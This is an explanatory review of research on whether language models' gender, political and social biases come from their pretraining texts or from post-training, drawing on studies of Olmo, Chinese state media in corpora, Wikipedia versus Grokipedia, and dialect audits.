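If a model only reproduced its corpus, a developer could predict its bias by counting words in the corpus. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tried this with Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind Olmo 3, and OLMo 7B, a base model trained on it. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then had OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it write more than three million short texts in total about the same occupations.

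The base model closely reproduced the gender imbalance in the corpus and somewhat amplified it. On a scale where 0 means an even split between the sexes and 0.5 means that only one appears, the average score was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the base model's texts. In 18 of 22 sectors, however, the score rose by less than 0.10 or fell. Changing the decoding settings made little difference, so decoding probably does not explain the gap.

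Part of that gap may come from how the researchers measured it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the image generator Stable Diffusion, which at first seemed to amplify gender bias by 12.6 percentage points. But people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender in 68% of pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions had a higher share of men than the rest. When the researchers compared the model's images only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left out gender, the amplification fell to 4.4 points.

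In terms of the mixture formula, the first comparison used the wrong weights, because it compared the model's answer to one kind of prompt with the whole corpus. Thaler and colleagues likewise counted every sentence that mentioned an occupation, including those that say "female mechanic" because the writer found the mechanic's gender noteworthy. Their figure for amplification may therefore be too high, but finding out by how much would require repeating the count on sentences that resemble the prompts.

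Research on image classifiers gives further reasons for caution. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that the standard measure of amplification mixes up different effects and ignores how common each group is to begin with. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification changes with model size, the amount of training data and the stage of training, so a figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

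Someone who counts the men and women in the training texts can get even the direction of the bias wrong. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to write about workers whose sex the prompt did not state. After the first stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as in the base model. Yet the texts used in that stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly associated the 15 occupations tested with men, so a regulator relying on such counts would have expected a shift towards men.

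## What evidence links the training texts to a model's political and social leanings?

A lopsided corpus and a lopsided answer don't prove that one caused the other, as the word counts for Olmo 3 showed. A causal claim needs evidence that different texts would have produced different answers. Researchers have used three designs, ranked here from the weakest evidence of a cause to the strongest:

| Design | What the researchers do | What a clear result proves | What remains open |
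|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Measure the lean of the texts and the lean of the answers, and compare the two | Texts and answers lean the same way | Whether the texts are the reason |
| Audit | Vary the question, for example its language, and compare the answers | The model treats the two questions differently | Whether the reason is pretraining, later training or something else |
| Intervention | Train the same model on different texts and compare the answers | The change of texts changed the answers | Whether the effect would be as large in a commercial model |

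An audit is better evidence than a correlation only if it tests for a result that rival explanations don't predict. For example, a chatbot might describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English because of the tone of the language. It would then describe other governments more favourably in Chinese too, so a difference that appears only for China would rule out that explanation.

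In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out that a property of the texts is a cause of a model's behaviour if changing it measurably changes that behaviour, even when other causes remain. The usual weakness of such interventions is scale, because most researchers alter only a small model or a short stretch of training.

### Chinese state media in the training texts

Waight and colleagues combined all three designs in the most thorough investigation of a political bias, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They examined whether governments that control their media also influence chatbots they do not control. Five of their six studies concern China.

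Waight and colleagues began with two collections of Chinese news, which they call "state-coordinated media". One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts that the central government had told newspapers to print. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. In the first study, they searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

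For each pair of documents, software counted every sequence of five words and calculated how far the two sets of counts overlap:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of times that sequence $i$ appears in document $a$. The result is 0 for documents with no sequence in common and 1 for identical ones. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. For two documents of equal length without repetitions, a result of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences, which rarely happens without copying.

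Of 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched state-coordinated text. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. State-coordinated text is therefore most common on the subjects where a government has most reason to influence opinion.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who excluded government domains would miss most of them.

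The researchers also report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio looks large because it compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. For a fairer comparison, they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, using a collection of similar size, and the ratio was still a striking 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original ending. A phrase counted as memorised if few enough character changes would turn one ending into the other.

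The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a share at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. The researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the models had very probably trained on them rather than guessing them. But a model can memorise a slogan without adopting its point of view, so this study can't show any effect on answers to political questions.

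*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment, and they could write 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave them more chances to produce a match.

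### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such texts change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. The first version used scripted news, the second used unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and the third used ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They then gave each version the same English training as an assistant.

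GPT-4o compared the answers to 144 questions about China from a model trained on Chinese documents with those from a Llama model that had not received them. If the documents had no effect, the first model's answer would be more favourable to the government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time. Web pages and unscripted news also moved the answers in the government's favour, but less. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative, because the two covered the same topics and differed mainly in who wrote them.

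One question, asked in Chinese, was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

The shift was largest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese and then Korean, which share tokens with Chinese. English answers shifted too. Shared tokens may also explain why English manifestos changed a model's opinions almost equally in five western European languages in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues. Those languages share an alphabet and many word fragments.

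The experiment shows that scripted news can bias a model, but the 80% figure probably exaggerates the effect in practice. Models are influenced most by what they learn last, and here the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining instead of being scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, though they got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

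### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't change how commercial models are trained, so they can only vary the questions. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, all translated into one language, without knowing which were originally in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of them found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China. On 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

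The researchers repeated the test with more questions and used language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A generally more positive tone in Chinese would not produce this difference between countries.

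The fifth study used questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages remained, so the researchers' wording had not caused it.

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so a country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in the local language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical.

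This last result is a correlation between countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They may be poorer, or have less independent writing online for reasons other than censorship. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China in the same languages.

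Two pages on the project's website update the audits. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models from five companies, all of which still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds that local-language answers are more favourable in countries where the press is less free. Unlike the original paper, both pages exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language. In the cross-national audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the two models' results are based on rather different sets of questions.

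Comparing a model's answers in two languages can't detect a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese in only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers already praised the Chinese political system, and it was the most pro-China model in both languages. Such a comparison also can't separate the influence of the corpus from choices that a company makes later, perhaps under legal pressure.

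The researchers accept that none of the six studies is decisive on its own. They could not compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that had never trained on state media, and their two collections capture only part of a government's influence on what people write. They argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six results. This argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown, and a company could hide it by translating every question into English before the model answers. The researchers have no evidence that governments planted texts to influence models, though they expect some to try.

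### Left and right in open corpora

Most political writing on the web carries no label, unlike scripted news, whose author is known. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used two language models to classify documents sampled from six English training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They chose three model families whose corpora do not overlap.

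| Training set | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

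Each set had between 1.66 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. More than 93% of the documents in every set were neutral, and most of those were not about politics. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a test on American news. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning text in the three corpora that list web addresses.

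Ceron and colleagues then compared the texts with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. They scored each training set on each issue as

$$S=\frac{\text{supporting documents}-\text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents}+\text{opposing documents}}$$

If 70 documents support a larger welfare state and 30 oppose it, the score is 0.4. To score the models, the researchers used the same voting advice statements as Weeber and colleagues. They worded each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, which makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of wording.

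The texts' scores correlated with the models' scores at $r=0.88$ on average, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining corpus, $r$ was 0.92. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers.

These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points, one per issue. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Most of the texts and models also support welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and oppose free-market economics, restrictive migration and restrictive financial policy. Two sources that share these positions will usually correlate fairly strongly, even if they differ a good deal in how firmly they hold them.

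A further difficulty is that the pretraining corpora closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues. If a model $M$ correlates with its own corpus $A$, and $A$ with another corpus $B$, the correlation between $M$ and $B$ can't be lower than

$$r_{MA}\,r_{AB}-\sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

If two of the three correlations are 0.92 and 0.96, the third must be at least 0.77. Olmo 3 would therefore match a typical rival's corpus fairly well, even though Olmo 3 never trained on that corpus. We can't tell from the correlation whether the model learned its stances from its own mix of texts, or whether web text and chatbots both lean left for some other reason.

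Ceron and colleagues say that their results are not causal, and they don't recommend equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing texts. Their most useful finding for a regulator may be that corpora from different developers, who filtered the web in different ways, lean in the same direction on all eight issues. The strength of the lean differs significantly on only a few, such as economic and foreign policy. Switching from one large web corpus to another would therefore probably do little to change a model's politics.

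### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

Deliberately changing the political texts a model is trained on can greatly change its leanings. Ceron and colleagues cite several earlier attempts, including *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng and others (2023), which together suggested that researchers could make a model slightly less left-leaning. A more recent experiment produced a much clearer shift.

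In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how readily language models accept the arguments of left-wing and right-wing users. They first replayed 5,376 debates from Debate.org, with a model in place of one participant. By the end, the models had accepted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users and 15.5% of right-wing users. But real debaters choose their own topics and sides, so the models may simply have agreed with the positions left-wing users tend to defend.

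To separate the two, the researchers created simulated users who argued for or against 62 political statements over five turns. Users of every political orientation defended both sides. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it is state overreach. Even then, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's.

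The intervention used Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. Elbouanani and colleagues found 52,304 political articles that exist in both, and trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models on each version. They then repeated the simulated debates. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring left-wing users:

| Extra training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
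|---|---|---|
| None | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Training the smaller model on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia moved the gap from +13.1 to −1.2 points. Because −1.2 is not statistically different from zero, Grokipedia removed the model's preference for left-wing users without clearly reversing it. Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, especially in the larger model, which suggests that some of the change comes from extra training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. Comparing the two encyclopedias controls for this, and the gap still differs by 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one.

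This is the strongest evidence so far that political texts can change a model's political behaviour, because the model, the topics and the training method were the same in both conditions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of political slant. Elbouanani and colleagues cite a study that found Grokipedia's political content to be further right than Wikipedia's, but the two may also differ in style, length and sources, any of which could affect how a model debates.

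The result is also weak evidence of how much Grokipedia would matter in an ordinary corpus. The articles came to about 165 million tokens, equal to 0.003% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and the models learned from them last. Their outsized effect may be due to this timing as well as to their content.

The confidence intervals also call for caution. They reflect variation between questions, but the researchers used a single random seed throughout, so we don't know how much the results would differ if the training were repeated on the same articles. Both models did move in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

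### Pronouns and professions

Researchers studying gender bias have changed the training texts more precisely. Nadkarni and colleagues worked with OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's developers published its training texts in their original order, along with copies of the model saved during training, so anyone can go back to a saved copy, edit the texts that come next, repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the original.

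Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias with 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. It is biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession than when it doesn't. They chose professions for which the model showed this bias, found the training documents that mentioned them, and replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other sex.

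After retraining, both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models were less biased, for both male and female stereotypes. The smaller model, which had been more biased, improved more. An earlier experiment on Pythia models had the same result when pronouns were swapped late in pretraining. Here the researchers made the change early and stopped before the end of training, so the improvement might have faded if the models had gone on to learn from unedited text.

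Their experiments on facts show why searching for the obvious passages may not be enough. When they removed documents that mentioned, for example, both Paris and France, the model learned facts about the pair less well. But its accuracy was still at least 30 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. To prevent the learning altogether, they had to remove every document that mentioned either one, which in some runs meant over 40% of the documents. If stereotypes work similarly, deleting the sentences that state them would leave much of the bias in place.

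Repeating an identical stretch of training also gave slightly different results each time, which the researchers attribute to how the work is spread across processors. They therefore trained every version at least three times, a good precaution for anyone who wants to attribute a small change in bias to a change in the texts.

Evidence from speech translation also suggests that the link between words and bias is loose. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared models' choices of grammatical gender with their training corpus. The corpus used masculine forms more often overall, and so did the models. But the models did not always give each term the gender it most often had in the corpus. They seem to have learned a general preference for the masculine, which checking the corpus one profession at a time would underestimate.

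### Stereotypes and dialects

For other social biases, most of the evidence comes from audits. *StereoTales* (2026) examined 23 models from 10 developers for links between social groups and particular traits. Each model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations, and a quarter of all those found appeared in at least half of the models. The paper suggests that this overlap likely comes from shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods.

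Shared web text is a plausible explanation for the overlap in stereotypes between companies' models, given how similar the political corpora are. But developers also copy each other's post-training methods and train on the output of each other's models. The overlap makes it unlikely that these stereotypes are accidents of a single company's training, though it isn't enough to identify which shared data or method to change.

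The evidence on dialect has the same gap. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an experiment by Hofmann and others in which models expressed fairly positive views of African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect indicated it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives about housing than they did standard American English with the same meaning.

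The models did not consistently penalize Standard Nigerian English, and in some contexts the pattern reversed. Its speakers share a nationality and race with speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, so a dialect's prestige seems to matter separately from its speakers' identity.

*Dialect vs Demographics* attributes the prejudice to the training corpora, citing the finding by Deas and colleagues that filters remove much of the text in African American Language. That finding doesn't establish the cause, because Deas and colleagues counted documents and did not test any model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* also mentions that the automatic scorers developers use in preference training often rate text in the dialect lower, so a model could acquire the prejudice at that stage even if its pretraining corpus represented the dialect well.

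An experiment like the one with pronouns could help settle the matter. Researchers would restore the missing documents to a stretch of pretraining, retrain the model and repeat the audit. But first choosing which documents to restore is harder than swapping "he" for "she". When Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers which texts stereotyped the dialect's speakers, the three agreed no more often than chance would predict.

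## Does the bias come from pretraining or from later training?

The experiments with scripted Chinese news and edited pronouns show that pretraining texts can bias a model. But the chatbots people use also go through post-training, which could be the source of their biases. Some developers release both a base model and the chatbot they made from it, so researchers can compare the two.

### Base models and chatbots from seven companies

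*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven such pairs of models, each from a different company. Bladon and Bent wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft for entering its airspace. Eight countries took turns in the roles, which gave 28 pairs of countries. The models read the accounts in English, French and Chinese, and each had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably.

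The researchers also swapped the order of the countries and the roles of aggressor and defender, so an unbiased model would favour no country on average. They based their main results on 31 of the 79 accounts because, in the others, the models too often favoured the same country on both questions, which suggests the models were reacting to the wording.

The researchers measured each preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers:

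$$\log\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

At 0, the model is equally likely to choose either country. At +1 it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose China, and at +3 about 20 times. Negative numbers favour the other country. These are the English results for the four Chinese companies, with small differences due to rounding:

| Company and model | Base model | Chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
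| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model had no significant preference, but the chatbot was about 18 times as likely to side with China as with the other country. The odds of siding with China rose by a factor of $e^{3.06}$, or about 21, from the base model to the chatbot. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the chatbot's odds, not the size of the change.

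The models from Mistral AI, Meta and Google moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. So in six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction you would expect from the company's home country.

Qwen's preference for China doesn't seem to depend on facts about real countries. Among eight invented countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Telling Qwen to be neutral weakened its preference for China but did not remove it.

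### Weak points in the comparison

Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Baichuan's chatbot was not statistically different from neutral, and the other two leaned slightly against China. If the direction of each shift were random, a result at least as lopsided as six out of seven would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives 3.2%.

GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions. They exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral, but still count it among the six models that moved as expected. Without GLM, five out of six models moved as expected, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

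The method may also miss some of a base model's preferences. A base model mostly continues text, so a multiple-choice question about justified conduct may not bring out associations that would appear in a news story. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. The other base models gave them at least 99%, but this shows only that they answered in the right format. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot tell whether post-training created the preferences or made existing ones measurable.

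Qwen's preference also shrank when the researchers let the chatbot write a sentence or two of reasoning before it answered. It then chose China and the other country about equally often, and its log-odds fell from +2.91 to +0.84. GLM's log-odds fell from −0.10 to −2.47, which is strongly against China. All the models are small, and the researchers left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese companies probably have the strongest preferences. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a larger chatbot or on other questions.

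The paper's own figures also provide some evidence that the bias comes from pretraining. All seven base models favoured China more when the account was in Chinese than when it was in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would agree less than 2% of the time. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that Chinese prompts bring out more favourable views of China. Post-training cannot explain the effect in the base models, except perhaps in GLM. However, the effect may come from the translations rather than pretraining, because Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Five of the chatbots also favoured China more in Chinese, while two, including Qwen, favoured it less. On average, the language effect was not significantly larger in the chatbots than in their base models.

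### Following models through post-training

Companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to work out which part of post-training changed a model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) therefore post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families themselves. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

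For supervised training, the researchers compared two popular sets of example dialogues: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a language model. Among the examples on the topics studied, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, and the models picked up these tendencies. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. The makers of both sets wanted to help models follow instructions and did not intend to give them opinions.

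Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed the answers much less, although one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style, so they provide little signal for changing the model's position. When Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, preference training could change the model's position substantially.

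*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested a different tendency, the preference for harmless options, after each training stage of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chatbot. This preference hardly changed in supervised training and then jumped in preference training. A related Olmo 3 model built for reasoning went through the same stages but never acquired the preference for harmless options. The reasoning model's preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the chatbot's compared replies to users. This suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than the use of preference training itself.

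Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at every stage of training with 4,442 questions that have many acceptable answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a model as biased on a question if it gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. They then put the question in 30 everyday settings, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if the model usually still gave the same answer in these settings and "shallow" if it did not.

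Between the base model and the end of post-training, the share of questions affected by deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share affected by shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. For example, the base model already favoured the monarch butterfly, and it still did after supervised training. But when asked for a random number, the base model always answered 1, and after supervised training it usually answered 42.

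The total could stay stable even if the answers a model favours change. After supervised training, the favoured answer matched the base model's for 62% of the deepest biases and 21% of the shallowest. Depth is therefore a useful clue that a bias comes from pretraining, but many deep biases seem to have formed or changed later.

Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove, but further training on varied answers reduced both deep and shallow biases by about 40%. The drop was 4.5 percentage points for deep biases and 10.3 for shallow ones because there were fewer deep biases to begin with. A system prompt written to encourage variety was, however, less effective on deep biases, removing 15% of them compared with 23% of shallow ones. Political biases may respond differently, and a preference for one party matters much more than a preference for one butterfly.

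### What pretraining contributes to later biases

A chatbot's bias can come from pretraining even if its base model scores near zero on a test for that bias. An experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational decision-making, shows why. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 of these biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate and checked whether it chose more when they first asked if it intended to allocate over 74%.

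They took two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5-11B, and the sets of instructions that had turned each into an assistant. Then they trained each base model on each set three times, with different random seeds. Models trained on the same instructions should have similar scores if the instructions caused the biases, and models built on the same base model should have similar scores if pretraining did.

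The base model mattered more than the instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits the scores, grouping by base model reached 0.10 and grouping by instructions reached 0.03. Both numbers are low because the groups overlapped a lot, but only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

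One bias is a tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, OLMo scored 0.04 as a base model and −0.32 after its original post-training, while T5 went from −0.03 to +0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions between the two models, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it. Something in the base models therefore determined how they would respond to further training, even though they had scored about the same. In a simple before-and-after comparison, almost all of the change would seem to come from post-training. Qwen's neutral base model could have a hidden tendency of this kind too, although nobody has tried the swap on it.

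These results reflect pretraining as a whole, not only the choice of texts, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as corpus. In the main experiment, the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much post-training could change the models. The fully trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral reduce this concern.

Pretraining can influence the automatic scorers that guide preference training, because developers usually build a scorer from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten scorers built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a scorer based on Llama rated "Freedom" highest and one based on Gemma rated "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both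 on the same preferences. More generally, Llama scorers favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma scorers favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying Llama and Gemma models before any post-training.

They then trained their own scorers on identical data. The difference between the scorers based on Llama and Gemma shrank with more human preference data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome it. A scorer based on Qwen still differed from the others after that many. Most of the tests used single words, so it isn't clear how much such a difference would affect a long answer about politics.

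### Partisan patterns beneath neutral answers

Post-training can also make a model's answers neutral without removing what it learned about politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for information about party affiliation inside the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam recorded these numbers for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and fitted a formula, called a probe, to predict the author's party from them. At layer 18, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time.

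A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tam also changed the numbers while the model was writing. Pushing them in the Democratic direction produced text praising Medicare for All as equitable. Pushing them in the Republican direction produced an apparently invented quotation from a real congressman, calling the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". The control was imprecise, and one push in the Republican direction produced a complaint that enlarging the Supreme Court would be a power grab by Trump.

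In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the chatbot and its base model the same 84 unfinished sentences. The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that abortion access should be a right. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank. The mixture formula would predict this, since the phrase is typical of the think tank's own writing. The chatbot gave balanced summaries of the political subjects. Its scores along the partisan direction spanned 0.40, compared with 1.75 for the base model.

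Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the partisan pattern and the text the model writes. In this study, pushing the chatbot towards particular political themes, such as attacks on Biden, left its answers balanced, while the same push made the base model partisan. But in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the chatbot along the whole partisan direction did change its answers, so post-training probably only weakened the connection. Tam fitted the probe to the chatbot, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship. The sentences the base model wrote are better evidence that it contained partisan material before post-training. All of this evidence comes from one small model.

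Acceptable answers can also hide stereotypes. Hofmann and others found that dialect alone drew out a prejudice that a mention of race did not. Post-training may teach a model how to speak about a group that the prompt names, while leaving other associations in place. A tester who asks only direct questions would then underestimate the bias.

The format of a test also matters when measuring political bias. Tam points out that many studies reporting a left-wing lean make the model agree or disagree with a statement, so it cannot present both sides. That format may partly cause the lean. But people sometimes ask a chatbot for a straight answer, and a lean that appears only then still affects them.

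### Does cleaner pretraining make a model easier to correct?

If post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier, removing the offending texts from pretraining looks like the more thorough remedy. Research on this is mixed. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced the stereotypes in pretrained models before training them further as classifiers for two tasks, but this did little to make the classifiers less discriminatory. When the model was already pretrained, simple changes to how often words appeared together in the later training data also did little. Each classifier learned only one narrow task, so these results are an imperfect guide to a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

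Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that some toxic text in pretraining may even help. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Then they tried several ways of making each model less toxic. Software rated the models' writing from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text:

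| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised training | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it. With every type of correction, it was less toxic. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a correction can target it more precisely. Steering, the method Tam used, changes the model's internal numbers as it writes. Its benefit was greatest with 10% 4chan text and shrank above that.

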